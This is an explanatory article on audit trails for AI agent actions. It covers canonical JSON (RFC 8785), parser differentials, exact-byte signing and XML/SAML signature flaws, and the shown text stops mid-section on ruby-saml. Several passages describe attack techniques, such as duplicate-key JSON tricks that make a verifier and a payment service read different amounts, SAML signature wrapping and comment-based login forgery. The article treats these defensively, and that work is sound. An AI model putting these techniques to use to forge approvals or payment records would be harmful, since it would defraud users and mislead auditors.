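# Canonical representations of AI agent actions and trustworthy audit trails

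## How one agent action comes to have many records

An audit trail is a set of records from which someone who was not there can work out what happened, who did it and on whose authority. AI agents make such trails harder to keep because a single step by an agent passes through several programs, often belonging to different companies, and each program records it in its own format. A canonical representation is an agreed way of writing an action down, so that everyone who records the same action produces the same text and can compare copies. Engineers used this idea for signed documents and web addresses long before agents existed, with uneven results.

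An action here means a step by an agent that has an effect outside the model, such as a payment, an email or a file change. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, define an agent more strictly as software whose behavior comes wholly or partly from a non-deterministic decision process, typically a large language model. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not yet settled where work on this subject belongs. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on it, which the IETF declined in July 2026.

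A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act for it. A tool is a piece of functionality that a developer describes to the model, such as looking up the weather, issuing a refund or releasing a payment. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, giving the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model emits the request but never runs anything itself, and that other code carries out the request and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop.

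A tool gateway often sits between the agent and its tools. This program forwards each call to the right server and may also refuse calls that break a company's policy, limit how many go through, or log them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

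### One payment, six records

*The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes computing a name for an action from the action's fields. One of its examples is a payment of 4,000 dollars for invoice 7781. Of the records in the table, only the tool call comes from the draft. The others illustrate what the payment would leave behind if a bookkeeper had asked an agent to make it.

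| Record | Written by | How the payment appears |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Bookkeeper | "Please pay invoice 7781" |
| Approval screen | Agent application | "Pay $4,000.00 to Example Vendor Ltd for invoice 7781?" |
| Tool call | Language model | amount_usd 4000, beneficiary vendor@example.com, memo "invoice 7781" |
| Web request | Client software | The same arguments inside a wrapper, with the tool's name given twice |
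| Log entry | Agent operator's software | "14:02:11 payment executed" |
| Bank's entry | Bank | "Debit 4,000.00 USD, account ending 0193, ref INV-7781" |

The bookkeeper's request doesn't include an amount. The agent got the figure from the invoice, so the first record where a person could check the amount is the approval screen, which the agent's application composed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny any tool call and that the application show the call's inputs to the user before sending them. The specification leaves the design of the screen to the developer, so one application might print the raw arguments while another might turn them into a friendly sentence and drop the memo.

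The format of a tool call depends on whose model wrote it. OpenAI's models return the arguments as JSON text, a common format that writes data as names and values between braces, and the application must decode it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows the arguments as an object under the name "input". MCP puts the object under "arguments", and Schrock's draft puts it under "args". A framework, the library on which a developer builds an agent, may also fill in default arguments after the model has finished writing, so the tool receives arguments that the model did not write.

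Next the client software sends the call to a server. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, and leaving out some metadata that every request must also carry, the web request for this payment would look roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: payment.release
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "payment.release",
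   "arguments": {"memo": "invoice 7781",
                 "beneficiary": "vendor@example.com",
                 "amount_usd": 4000}}}
```

The lines at the top are headers and the part in braces is the body. The tool's name is in both, so that a gateway can route or authorize the call without reading the body. Client software may write the names in a JSON object in any order, since the order has no meaning, and in this copy the memo comes first.

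One payment can leave two such requests in the gateway's files, neither of them a duplicate or a mistake. If the server needs confirmation partway through, it replies under MCP that it needs more input. The client then repeats the original call with the requested input attached, and the protocol requires the repeated call to have a different ID.

No money has moved yet. The effect boundary, the point at which a request begins to change something, lies inside the payment service, which turns an email address into an account number and instructs the bank. The bank's entry contains the account number but not the email address. An auditor needs the payment service's lookup to connect the two, because cleaning up the text of the records can't match an email address to an account number.

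The log entry holds the least information of the six records. Kühlewind and Birkholz use "payment executed" as their example of what conventional logs record about a financial transaction, and they object that such an entry has no link to what the user wanted, who approved the payment or how the task reached the agent. Longer chains of agents make this worse. In another of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

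Having several records of one action can be useful, though comparing them is difficult. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's side, the agent and the outside service each to write their own, so that nobody has to trust a single party's account. Two matching entries from parties with no reason to cover for each other would prove much more than six from the agent's own software.

### Bytes, digests and signatures

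Computers compare records as bytes. A byte is the basic unit of stored data, a number from 0 to 255. In the usual text encoding, the amount 4000 takes four bytes, one for each digit. Serialization turns data in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes. The client serializes the payment when it writes the amount, beneficiary and memo as JSON. A parser does the reverse. The payment server's parser reads those bytes and passes the number 4000 to the code that moves the money.

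Canonicalization turns equivalent representations into one agreed sequence of bytes, called the canonical form. For this payment, the rules might fix the order of the three names, strip the spaces between them, and require 4000 instead of 4000.0.

Once there is a canonical form, a digest can stand in for it. A digest is the short fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it changes if the input bytes change. In Schrock's draft the calculation is one line, with SHA-256 (a widely used hash function) applied to the canonical bytes:

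digest = SHA-256(canonical_bytes(action_object))

The digest is always 32 bytes long, regardless of the input's size. When the input is the vendor payment plus the tool's name and address, the digest begins "FdawgFwgN5tA" when written as text. Changing the amount to 4001 produces a completely different digest, and comparing the two digests doesn't reveal that the payments differ by only a dollar.

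A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from some bytes, usually from their digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the bookkeeper's device signs the canonical form of the payment, the bank can later verify that this key signed exactly those bytes. The signature does not show how the bookkeeper or any program interpreted them.

### Different bytes for the same payment

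The amount 4000 can also appear in JSON as 4000.0 or 4e3. An ordinary parser will produce the same number from all three, but their digests will be unrelated. Reordering the fields, adding a space, or renaming a field also changes the digest, and all of these differences can arise without any bad intent.

Schrock reports a case from shipped software in which two adapters (small connecting programs) from the same project hashed the same tool arguments under different field names. One adapter also hashed an extra value calculated from the arguments. As a result, identical calls got digests that could never match. The draft does not name the project, and a single case does not establish how common the problem is, but it does show that the problem can arise within one team, without an attacker or a careless outsider.

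Canonicalization removes only the differences that its rules cover. Schrock's draft treats the numbers 4000 and 4000.0 as the same value but the strings "1.50" and "1.5" as different, and leaves it to whoever first writes the record to choose one spelling and use it consistently. The draft also defines a second way to describe a payment, with the amount as a string, the currency in a separate field and the beneficiary as a digest of the account number. The invoice payment would have a different identifier when described this way than when described as a tool call, even within the same scheme.

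Because of these differences, the records can't be reliably compared by their raw digests. A monitor that matched raw digests across the six records of the payment would raise an alarm every time, even when nothing was wrong, and the people receiving the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. A mismatch between digests from different formats is not evidence of tampering, or of anything else, until someone has shown that both formats would have produced the same bytes for the same action.

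### The same bytes, read as different payments

The opposite case, in which two programs read the same bytes but extract different content, is more dangerous. Security writers call this a parser differential. For example, if a JSON object contains the same name twice, one program may use one of the values and a second program the other. Schrock's draft tells implementers to reject such objects before doing anything else, because otherwise the program that verifies a record and the program that interprets it may select different values.

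Suppose the bookkeeper's device signs an ambiguous payment record. The verifying program reads the amount as 4,000 dollars, finds the signature valid and passes the record on. The program that releases the money reads a different amount from the same bytes. The signature is valid and the digest matches in the approval, in the log and at the bank. None of these checks detects the discrepancy, because they test only the bytes, which never changed.

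Headers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) raise a closely related problem because a request now carries the tool's name in both the header and the body. A gateway might apply its policy to the name in the header while the server runs the tool named in the body. The MCP version that introduced these headers therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ. A gateway that enforces policy on the headers should also check that the request uses a protocol version with this rule, and reject it otherwise, because older versions don't require the comparison.

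According to the same document, when a header repeats a whole-number argument, the server should compare the values as numbers, so that 42.0 and 42 count as equal. Otherwise, harmless differences in formatting would cause valid requests to be rejected. But the server has to parse both values to compare them this way, and every additional parser is one more program that might interpret something differently. Leniency about formatting therefore reduces false alarms but creates more chances for disagreement, and most design choices in canonicalization involve this tradeoff. For payments, there is a good case for leaning strict, since a rejected request has to be retried, while a misread one may cost 4,000 dollars.

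### What an auditor has to ask

Given a pile of records about invoice 7781, an auditor has three questions to settle.

One way to tell whether records concern the same action is to label them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant pass along a shared trace identifier and copy it into its records, which makes the records easy to collect. But the identifier doesn't depend on the records' content, so an approval for 4,000 dollars and a transfer of 40,000 could carry the same one. Their digests would differ, because a digest is computed from the content. However, if the agent pays the invoice twice by mistake, the two payments have the same amount, beneficiary and memo, and so the same digest. Schrock's draft allows for an optional field that distinguishes one occurrence from another, and an auditor who wants to find double payments needs that field or something like it.

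A record can omit an action's material fields, the details that make it consequential, such as the amount or recipient of a payment. Schrock gives the example of an object that contains only the action "wire". Its digest is valid, but it doesn't commit anyone to an amount, a currency or a beneficiary. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has a sample action record for a calendar entry that includes the service, the operation, the agent, the user and the permission in force, but not what was entered in the calendar. A payment record that followed this pattern would name the payment service but omit the 4,000 dollars. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, so the finished format may differ.

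Altered records are easier to detect than missing ones. A tamper-evident log, for instance one in which each entry includes a digest of the previous entry, makes later changes detectable. But a log that never received an entry for the payment shows no sign of tampering. MCP recommends, but does not require, that client software log its tool calls, and that software usually belongs to the party under examination. The remedy is a record from a party that neither the agent nor its operating team controls, which for invoice 7781 is the bank's entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz also rely on independent records, but they acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened at its own boundary, or operators who collude across every role.

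## Turning a JSON record into one sequence of bytes

The usual rules for reducing a JSON record to a canonical form are the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), published as RFC 8785 (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020). The IETF publishes its standards in numbered documents called RFCs, but RFC 8785 is an independent submission, not a standard. The editor of the series published it for information, without taking a view on its value. Several proposals for naming agent actions nevertheless build on JCS.

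### The rules, applied to one payment

JCS accepts only I-JSON, a stricter subset of JSON. In I-JSON, no object may contain the same name twice, every string must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit the 64-bit floating-point format (a "double") that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers. If the record meets these conditions, a program parses it and writes it out again under fixed rules.

Take the payment for invoice 7781 again, with some extra fields to give the rules something to do:

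```
{
  "memo": "invoice 7781, caf\u00e9 order",
  "beneficiary": "vendor@example.com",
  "amount_usd": 4.0e3,
  "Urgent": false,
  "approvers": ["Li", "Ana"]
}
```

The program drops the line breaks and the spaces between items. It keeps spaces inside strings, because they are data. The value false needs no rule, since JSON allows only one spelling of it.

Strings need more care, because JSON lets a writer replace any character with a code. The sequence \u00e9 in the memo stands for é. Under JCS, the program writes é itself and uses codes only for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as tabs, each of which has one prescribed code.

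For numbers, JCS uses JavaScript's rules, which print the shortest decimal that parses back to the same double. So 4.0e3 becomes 4000, 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Whole numbers appear in full until they reach 1 followed by 21 zeros, which becomes 1e+21. Because the procedure is complex, Rundgren and colleagues left it out of their document and referred implementers to Google's JavaScript engine and the published Ryu algorithm.

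Next the program sorts the names by the numeric codes of their characters. Capital letters have lower codes than small ones, so "Urgent" moves to the front. If a field contained another object, the program would sort the names in that one too. The approvers stay in their original order, because order has a meaning in a JSON array. Finally the program encodes the text as UTF-8, and the result is a single line:

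```
{"Urgent":false,"amount_usd":4000,"approvers":["Li","Ana"],"beneficiary":"vendor@example.com","memo":"invoice 7781, café order"}
```

The line has 128 characters but 129 bytes, because é takes two bytes in UTF-8. Any program that follows the rules will, given the same data, produce those 129 bytes and therefore the same digest.

JCS sorts names by their UTF-16 encoding, which JavaScript, Java and Microsoft's .NET use for text. An implementer can mistakenly sort by UTF-8 bytes instead, which gives the same order for names in plain English letters but not for every script. In the test data from Rundgren and colleagues, an emoji comes before a certain Hebrew letter, and sorting by UTF-8 would swap them. They point out that such names are rare. A program that made this mistake would produce digests that don't match, which would be a nuisance, but someone would notice.

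To sign a record, the sender canonicalizes it, signs the result, and adds the signature to the original record as a new field. The sender can therefore keep the record's original line breaks and field order. The recipient parses the record, removes the signature field, canonicalizes the rest, and checks the signature against those bytes. *Signature Validation*, from the identity-checking company Yoti, gives customers nearly the same method, except that they set the signature field to an empty string instead of removing it. Both methods work, but a verifier who uses one on a record signed under the other will reject a valid signature, so two companies that both use RFC 8785 still need to agree on how to handle the signature field.

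### Numbers that change on the way through

A double can hold every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, and only some of the numbers above it. Just above 2^53 it can hold only the even ones. Suppose an agent pays into account 9007199254740993, and the record holds the account number as a JSON number. An ordinary parser has to round it:

9007199254740993 → 9007199254740992

Accounts ending in 992 and 993 now have the same canonical form and digest, so a signature on a payment to one is also valid for a payment to the other.

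JCS forbids the number ending in 993 because a double can't represent it exactly. But the parser usually rounds the number without warning before the canonicalizer receives it. In RFC 8785's worked example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333 without an error.

According to the current IETF standard for JSON, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017), programs that use doubles can be expected to agree exactly on a whole number only if it lies strictly between −2^53 and 2^53. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that parsers read 12345678901234567, which is outside that range, in three different ways: as the number itself, as 1.234567890123457e16, and as 4294967296. JavaScript's rules produce a fourth reading, 12345678901234568.

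Amounts with cents have a different problem, which is rounding error in arithmetic. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so a double stores only a close approximation of 26000.33. JCS prints that approximation as 26000.33, so programs can copy the amount without changing it. But a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 as doubles gets 0.30000000000000004, while accounting software that works in decimals gets 0.3. Their records of the same thirty-cent charge would have unrelated digests.

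Rundgren and colleagues require programmers to store numbers that don't suit a double, such as amounts of money, as strings. This prevents rounding, but as in Schrock's draft, whoever writes the record must then pick one spelling of each amount, and every program along the way must copy the string unchanged. Some parsers instead recognize a string as a date or a large integer, convert it to the programming language's own type, and later write it back in a different style. In RFC 8785's example, the time "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" comes back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", and the string "055" comes back as "55". Nearly every audit record has a timestamp, so implementers will probably meet this fault first.

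A canonicalizer could avoid most of this by rearranging the text without converting the digits into a number. The developer Neil (2024) makes the related argument that canonicalizing should be kept separate from judging whether values are valid, because a recipient checking a signature only needs to arrive at the signer's bytes, even if the two would disagree about which values make sense. Rundgren and colleagues grant that schemes that work on the text can handle any flavor of JSON, but they object that such schemes need major changes to parsers, which few people will make, whereas JCS works with existing JSON tools. That's a strong argument for using JCS for agent records, which pass through software from many companies, provided that whoever designs the record stores long numbers and money amounts as strings from the start.

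### Letters that look the same

The é in the memo can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on a screen. JCS leaves strings as they arrive, so the two versions of the memo have different bytes and different digests. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) gives another pair, the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega, which look the same but have different codes.

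Unicode has a procedure called normalization for merging equivalents like these. Rundgren and colleagues deliberately left it out and require every program involved to preserve strings as they are. That choice is defensible, because a canonicalizer that adjusted a beneficiary's name would produce a signature on text that nobody wrote. However, it causes an occasional false alarm when one program in the chain stores accents differently from the others.

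Names that look identical are harder to handle on the approval screen. If two beneficiaries' names look the same but are encoded differently, JCS correctly gives them different digests. But no rule about bytes can stop a bookkeeper from approving the wrong beneficiary in good faith, because the screen shows the names and not the digests.

### Duplicate names

RFC 8259 and RFC 8785 differ on whether an object may contain the same name twice. RFC 8259 states that names "SHOULD be unique", which is strong advice that an implementer may depart from for a good reason. It describes the behavior of software that receives duplicates as unpredictable. Many programs report only the last value, others reject the object, and some report every value. RFC 8785 forbids duplicates (MUST NOT), so a record with a duplicate name has no canonical form.

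The weaker wording is there for historical reasons. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), a post to a JavaScript mailing list, Douglas Crockford, who first specified JSON, wrote that in a perfect world the SHOULD would become a MUST, "but we can't". He suggested instead that parsers should reject duplicates, and that any parser that didn't would have to take the last value. RFC 8259 contains no such rule. In October 2025 one reader reported even the SHOULD as an error, because ECMA-404, a parallel standard for JSON, doesn't require unique names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) page shows that the report was rejected the next day.

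A canonicalizer that runs after a typical parser cannot enforce RFC 8785's ban on duplicate names, because the parser has already kept one value and discarded the other. The RFC does require the recipient to verify that the data is I-JSON before acting on it. But it also lists needing no changes to parsers as an advantage, and its sample code starts from an object that a parser has already built. An implementer who uses an ordinary parser and follows the signing steps can easily skip the check without knowing it.

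The database Apache CouchDB had a serious failure of this kind, though it didn't involve signatures. CouchDB had two JSON parsers, one in Erlang and one in JavaScript. A new user's record has a "roles" field, which determines what that user may do, and users may not assign roles to themselves. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), if a record had this field twice, CouchDB used the second value to decide whether to accept the record, but later used the first to determine the new user's permissions. An ordinary user could therefore create an administrator. Combined with another flaw, this let outsiders run commands on the server. Max Justicz discovered the bug, which affected every version until then.

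Both parsers were part of CouchDB, so its developers could have compared them at any time. The companies that handle an agent's payment can't compare theirs so easily. CouchDB's developers fixed the bug by making the Erlang parser keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser did, but a third program reading the same record might still keep the first.

### How often parsers disagree

In 2021, Jake Miller tested 49 JSON parsers by hand for Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*. The parsers covered ten groups of programming languages. When a key appeared twice, seven parsers kept the first value. Thirteen accepted comments, which the JSON standard doesn't allow. Given a number too large for a double, some parsers returned the word "Infinity", some returned a much smaller number, and one returned 0. Every language had at least one parser with risky behavior.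 The parsers that come with a programming language tended to follow the standard most closely, but developers often replace them with faster ones.

Miller found a Java parser that returned the first value when a program looked up a duplicated name in an object, but wrote out the last value when the program turned the object back into text. A recipient who verified a JCS signature with that parser would check the last value but act on the first.

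Miller also built a small shop to show the financial effect. Its cart service checked an order and passed the original text to a payment service, which used a different parser and read a different quantity. The shop shipped goods worth 700 dollars and charged 300. The cart service was running a schema validator, a program that checks whether fields have the right types and ranges, but it found nothing wrong because such validators check values the parser has already extracted.

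Hand-made tests cover only the cases the tester thinks of. Möller and colleagues automated the search. Their tool started with 566 JSON files from existing test collections, altered them repeatedly, fed each valid result to 22 parsers in five languages, and had every parser serialize what it had parsed. They had no authoritative interpretation to compare against, so they settled doubtful cases by a majority vote among three parsers. In 24 hours the tool collected 29,266 inputs that at least two parsers parsed differently. Many of those inputs trigger the same few faults, so the total is not a count of bugs.

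Only 29 of the 231 possible pairs of parsers agreed on everything. These were the pairs within one group of eight parsers, plus the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Many of the differences were small, such as the last digits of a long fraction, but even these are enough to change a digest. One of Google's Java parsers drops any field whose value is null when it writes a record back, so a canonicalizer placed after it would hash the record without that field.

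Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the pairs of parsers. This figure doesn't show that agreement has improved since 2024, because they also used malformed JSON and counted only differences that an attacker could exploit. They also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three ways around input checks. One was in HAProxy, a program that sits in front of web servers and forwards requests to them. In most cases, its functions for reading JSON values from untrusted data returned something different from what the server behind it would read. A tool gateway sits in the same position and would be open to the same problem.

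The parser in the standard library of Go, a language common in server software, keeps the last duplicate, as most parsers do, but it also ignores the difference between capital and small letters in names. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that the default parsers of JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java all treat names that differ only in case as distinct, that programmers could not turn off this behavior in Go, and that the firm's auditors had found serious vulnerabilities because of it. JCS also treats "amount" and "Amount" as two names, so a record that contained both would pass the check for duplicates and receive a valid canonical form, and a Go program might then merge them into one. A new version of the Go parser, still a proposal in June 2025, rejects duplicates and matches letters exactly.

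These studies chose parsers for popularity or variety and tested them with unusual input, so they don't measure how often parsers read ordinary payment records differently. Most ordinary records probably don't cause this problem, since correctly working software wouldn't normally write the same name twice. But someone could repeat a name deliberately to make a log and a bank read different amounts, and the studies suggest that a suitable pair of parsers would be easy to find.

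### Signing the bytes as sent

Engineers who distrust this parsing and rewriting propose a simpler method. The sender signs the exact bytes of the message, and the recipient checks the signature against the bytes that arrived, so nobody has to re-create them.

Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, made this an IETF standard. The sender first encodes the record in base64url, which spells out any bytes using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so that programs along the way have nothing to tidy up. The sender does the same with a short header that gives, among other things, the signing method. In a draft of the standard, Jones defines the text to be signed as the two encoded parts with a dot between them:

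base64url(header) + "." + base64url(record)

The record `{"amount_usd":4000}` would then be sent and logged as `eyJhbW91bnRfdXNkIjo0MDAwfQ`. *JSON Web Signature (JWS) Unencoded Payload Option* (Jones, 2016) later added a way to skip the encoding, mainly for records that are large or sent separately from their signatures.

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) applies the same idea to any kind of data. Its signature covers the data and a label for the data's type, each preceded by its length in bytes. For the same record, the signed text would be:

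```
DSSEv1 16 application/json 19 {"amount_usd":4000}
```

The type label stops anyone from passing off a signed document of one kind as another. The lengths mark where each part ends. Latacora describes how Amazon's first method for signing requests to its cloud services lacked such boundaries. It joined names and values with nothing between them, so two requests with different meanings could produce the same text, and a signature on one was valid for the other.

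Latacora, a security consultancy, calls canonicalization a "quagnet", a cross between a quagmire and a vulnerability magnet. Its main example is XML, where canonicalizing software and the receiving program read the same signed name differently. It recommends putting the signature outside the message and signing the exact bytes. This also helps with the order of work, because a recipient using DSSE can check the signature before parsing the record. Under JCS, the recipient has to parse the record first, which exposes the parser to text from anyone. Kivalo and Ginzboorg found five flaws that let a hostile JSON text crash or stall the program that parses it. With JWS, the recipient has to parse only the header before checking the signature, but Latacora still considers that a drawback.

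At least one project has moved away from canonical JSON. The software project in-toto produces signed records of how a program was built, so that users can check that nobody tampered with it, and its original signature format depended on canonical JSON. Krishna wrote in *in-toto*, the summary of a 2022 coding project, that canonicalization "should be avoided for security reasons" and set out to replace the format with DSSE. The security firm X41 D-Sec then audited the code over three weeks in February 2023, according to in-toto's *Security Audit '23*. One finding, which in-toto lists as informational, was that differences in JSON parsing can make one signature verify for different contents. The auditors evidently didn't consider it urgent, but it is the weakness one would expect from the parser studies.

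Rundgren and colleagues discuss the rival design, JWS, but argue that a JSON object should still be a JSON object after someone has signed it, because this simplifies system design, documentation and logging. An investigator who searched the logs for "4000", for example, would miss the encoded payment above. Rundgren and colleagues also expected readers to remember the trouble with XML signatures, which they blame mostly on programs interpreting intricate rules differently. JSON has no namespaces or default values, two of the features that made XML hard, and browsers already write strings and numbers the way JCS requires.

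Latacora partly agrees. Software that expects ordinary JSON can't handle a wrapped message, and if the signature has to be inside the object, every remedy has a drawback. For example, the sender can include the signed text as an extra field next to the readable ones, but that roughly doubles the size of the message, and the recipient then has to check that the two copies match.

The JCS side's reply is convincing about complexity but weaker about parsers, because simple rules don't help once a parser has discarded one of two duplicate keys. Signing the exact bytes doesn't solve this problem either, since CouchDB's two parsers would have disagreed just as much about a record with a valid DSSE signature. Signing exact bytes does have the worthwhile advantage that the recipient uses the same bytes it verified.

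For an audit trail, though, the choice depends on what the auditor wants to know. The exact bytes are better evidence that the bookkeeper's device sent a particular approval, and they need no interpretation. But an auditor also wants to know whether that approval and the payment service's record describe the same payment, and the two parties wrote their records separately, with their own software. Equivalent records can have different bytes, which matters a great deal when somebody compares them afterwards, even if, as Latacora argues, such differences rarely matter when a server is checking who sent a request.

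The two designs can also be combined. Canonical JSON is still valid JSON, and Rundgren and colleagues mention that a sender may transmit the canonical form itself. The sender could write the record in canonical form once, sign those bytes and keep them. Recipients would verify the bytes they received without rebuilding them, and other parties could still compute the same digest from their own data. People would have to read each record as one long line with its fields in alphabetical order, which seems a minor drawback.

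### Deterministic CBOR

Some designers prefer to replace JSON with CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a binary format for much the same kinds of data. CBOR distinguishes whole numbers from fractions and stores whole numbers of up to 64 bits exactly, so account number 9007199254740993 would not change. Plain CBOR still allows several encodings of the same value. For example, the number 4000 fits in three bytes, but a program may also use five or nine. Deterministic CBOR allows only one encoding by adding rules, such as always using the shortest form.

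Blockchain Commons, which promotes a strict variety of CBOR called dCBOR, states that two parties who assemble the same document from the same facts will produce identical bytes. As with JCS, this holds only if they also agree on which fields to include and what to call them. A binary format doesn't guarantee careful parsers either. In brief tests of CBOR and three similar formats, Bishop Fox found many of the problems it had found in JSON. Language models and the Model Context Protocol express tool calls in JSON, so an agent's operator who wanted CBOR records would have to translate every call.

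## XML signatures that verify one thing while the program reads another

In defending their JSON rules, Rundgren and colleagues recall the trouble with XML signatures, which has mostly involved logins. XML is an older text format that puts each item of data, called an element, between an opening and a closing tag. Elements can contain other elements. Engineers have canonicalized and signed XML for over twenty years. One of its main uses is single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once with the employer and then open other companies' services without further passwords.

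The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is the XML standard for single sign-on. Suppose the bookkeeper who pays invoice 7781 opens the payment service. The employer's identity provider, the system that checks passwords, writes and signs an assertion, a short XML statement of who the bookkeeper is. The bookkeeper's browser carries the assertion to the payment service, which checks the signature and reads the username. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* notes that the assertion must be signed because it passes through the user's browser, where the user could edit it.

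In a forged login, the service accepts a statement that the identity provider never issued and lets one person log in as another without a password. An intruder could approve a transfer at the payment service as the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's name would then appear in the service's log and in every later record that relied on the login.

### How the two stages work

An XML signature doesn't cover the assertion directly. The identity provider canonicalizes the assertion and hashes it, then puts the digest into a second piece of XML, the signed block, together with the assertion's ID and the names of the methods used. Then it canonicalizes that block and signs it:

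```
digest       = SHA-256(canonical form of the assertion)
signed block = assertion's ID + digest + names of the methods
signature    = sign(private key, canonical form of the signed block)
```

This design allows one signature to cover several items, each with its own digest in the block. The signature and the block usually sit inside the assertion they protect, so the software has to remove them before hashing the rest.

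The payment service has more to do than the identity provider. It has to find the signature in the message, use the ID to find the assertion, canonicalize and hash the assertion, and compare the result with the digest in the block. It also has to canonicalize the block and check the signature with the identity provider's public key. Only then should it read the username. Several of these steps require searching a document that an attacker may have rearranged. *On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with older signature formats, which hash the whole document once and append the signature.

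XML canonicalization also covers more than JSON canonicalization. It sorts the attributes (the named values inside an opening tag), fixes the encoding as UTF-8, and standardizes namespace declarations. A namespace ties a name to a particular vocabulary, which distinguishes SAML's "Assertion" from any other. Because a namespace can be declared on an outer element, an assertion's canonical form could change when someone moves the assertion into another message. To prevent this, SAML normally uses exclusive canonicalization. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-54419* that this version keeps only the namespace declarations that the signed part uses. Most SAML software also uses the variant that drops comments, which are notes for human readers.

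The essay *Why XML Security is Broken* argues that XML is too unstable to sign and that canonicalization rules don't really fix this. Later cases support the essay only in part. Canonicalization failed in two of the cases below, but in nearly all of them the software also checked one thing and then used another.

### Signature wrapping

Trail of Bits' *SAML* (2026) traces research on signature wrapping back to 2005. An attacker takes a message with a genuine signature and adds a forged assertion, leaving the original somewhere in the document. The verifying code follows the ID to the original assertion and correctly finds it unchanged. The login code selects an assertion differently, for example by taking the first one, and reads the forgery.

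Somorovsky and colleagues found that the signature-checking code typically passed only a yes or a no to the login code. A yes correctly indicated that the document contained a validly signed assertion, but it didn't identify which assertion was signed.

"On Breaking SAML" reports tests of 14 SAML systems over 18 months, 11 of which were open to signature wrapping. These included Salesforce, an IBM security gateway and Shibboleth, login software that many universities use. In three systems, including one that had resisted wrapping, an attacker could avoid the signature check altogether. Only Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source SimpleSAMLphp passed every test. The attacker didn't have to break any cryptography or intercept traffic. They needed only one signed assertion, even an expired one, and anyone with an ordinary account at the identity provider could get one.

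The obvious repairs did not stop the attacks. Three of the systems required a signature on the whole message instead of just the assertion, and the researchers got past all three. Salesforce responded to their report by refusing any message with more than one assertion. The researchers found no way around this by hand, but a few months later their automated tool found one.

OpenSAML, the library behind Shibboleth, already checked that the assertion it had verified and the one it was about to use had the same ID, and it rejected messages in which two elements shared an ID. But a bug in a library it depended on let some duplicates through. When that happened, the C++ version of OpenSAML verified the first element with the ID and the Java version verified the last, much as JSON parsers differ over duplicate names.

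### The comment flaw of 2018

Signature wrapping needs a second assertion in the message, but in December 2017 Kelby Ludwig, an engineer at the security company Duo, found a flaw that needed only a comment inside a username. His 2018 conference talk, *Identity Theft Attacks on Modern SSO Systems*, explains that the canonicalizer dropped the comment before hashing, so the digest still matched the full username that the identity provider had signed. But the parser stored the text before and after the comment as separate pieces, and the library read only the first piece as the username. A person whose username began with someone else's could therefore log in as that other person.

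Ludwig considered the parsers' behavior arguably correct, if unintuitive, and at least one parser's documentation described it. The libraries erred by verifying the canonical form and then giving the application the original document. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018) lists six affected libraries. The flaw was avoidable, since the same note lists many products that were safe, including those of Google, Microsoft and GitHub.

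The risk depended partly on how a service identified its users. According to Ludwig, random identifiers were hard to exploit, because cutting one short rarely produces another that exists. Numbered identifiers were easy to exploit. Account and invoice numbers have the same weakness, since most still look plausible without their last digit.

### Two parsers in one library

GitHub had used ruby-saml, a SAML library for the Ruby language, until 2014, and was considering a return to it when a researcher known as ahacker1 disclosed a way around its login check in October 2024. GitHub then invited selected researchers to examine the library. Both ahacker1 and GitHub's own Peter Stöckli noticed that ruby-saml parsed each message with two different parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. The second seems to have come in because the first couldn't canonicalize. Ruby-saml divided the work between them like this:

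| Item needed for the check | Parser that found it |
|---|---|
| Assertion to hash | Nokogiri |
| Digest to compare it with | REXML |
| Signed block | Nokogiri |
| Signature on the block | REXML |

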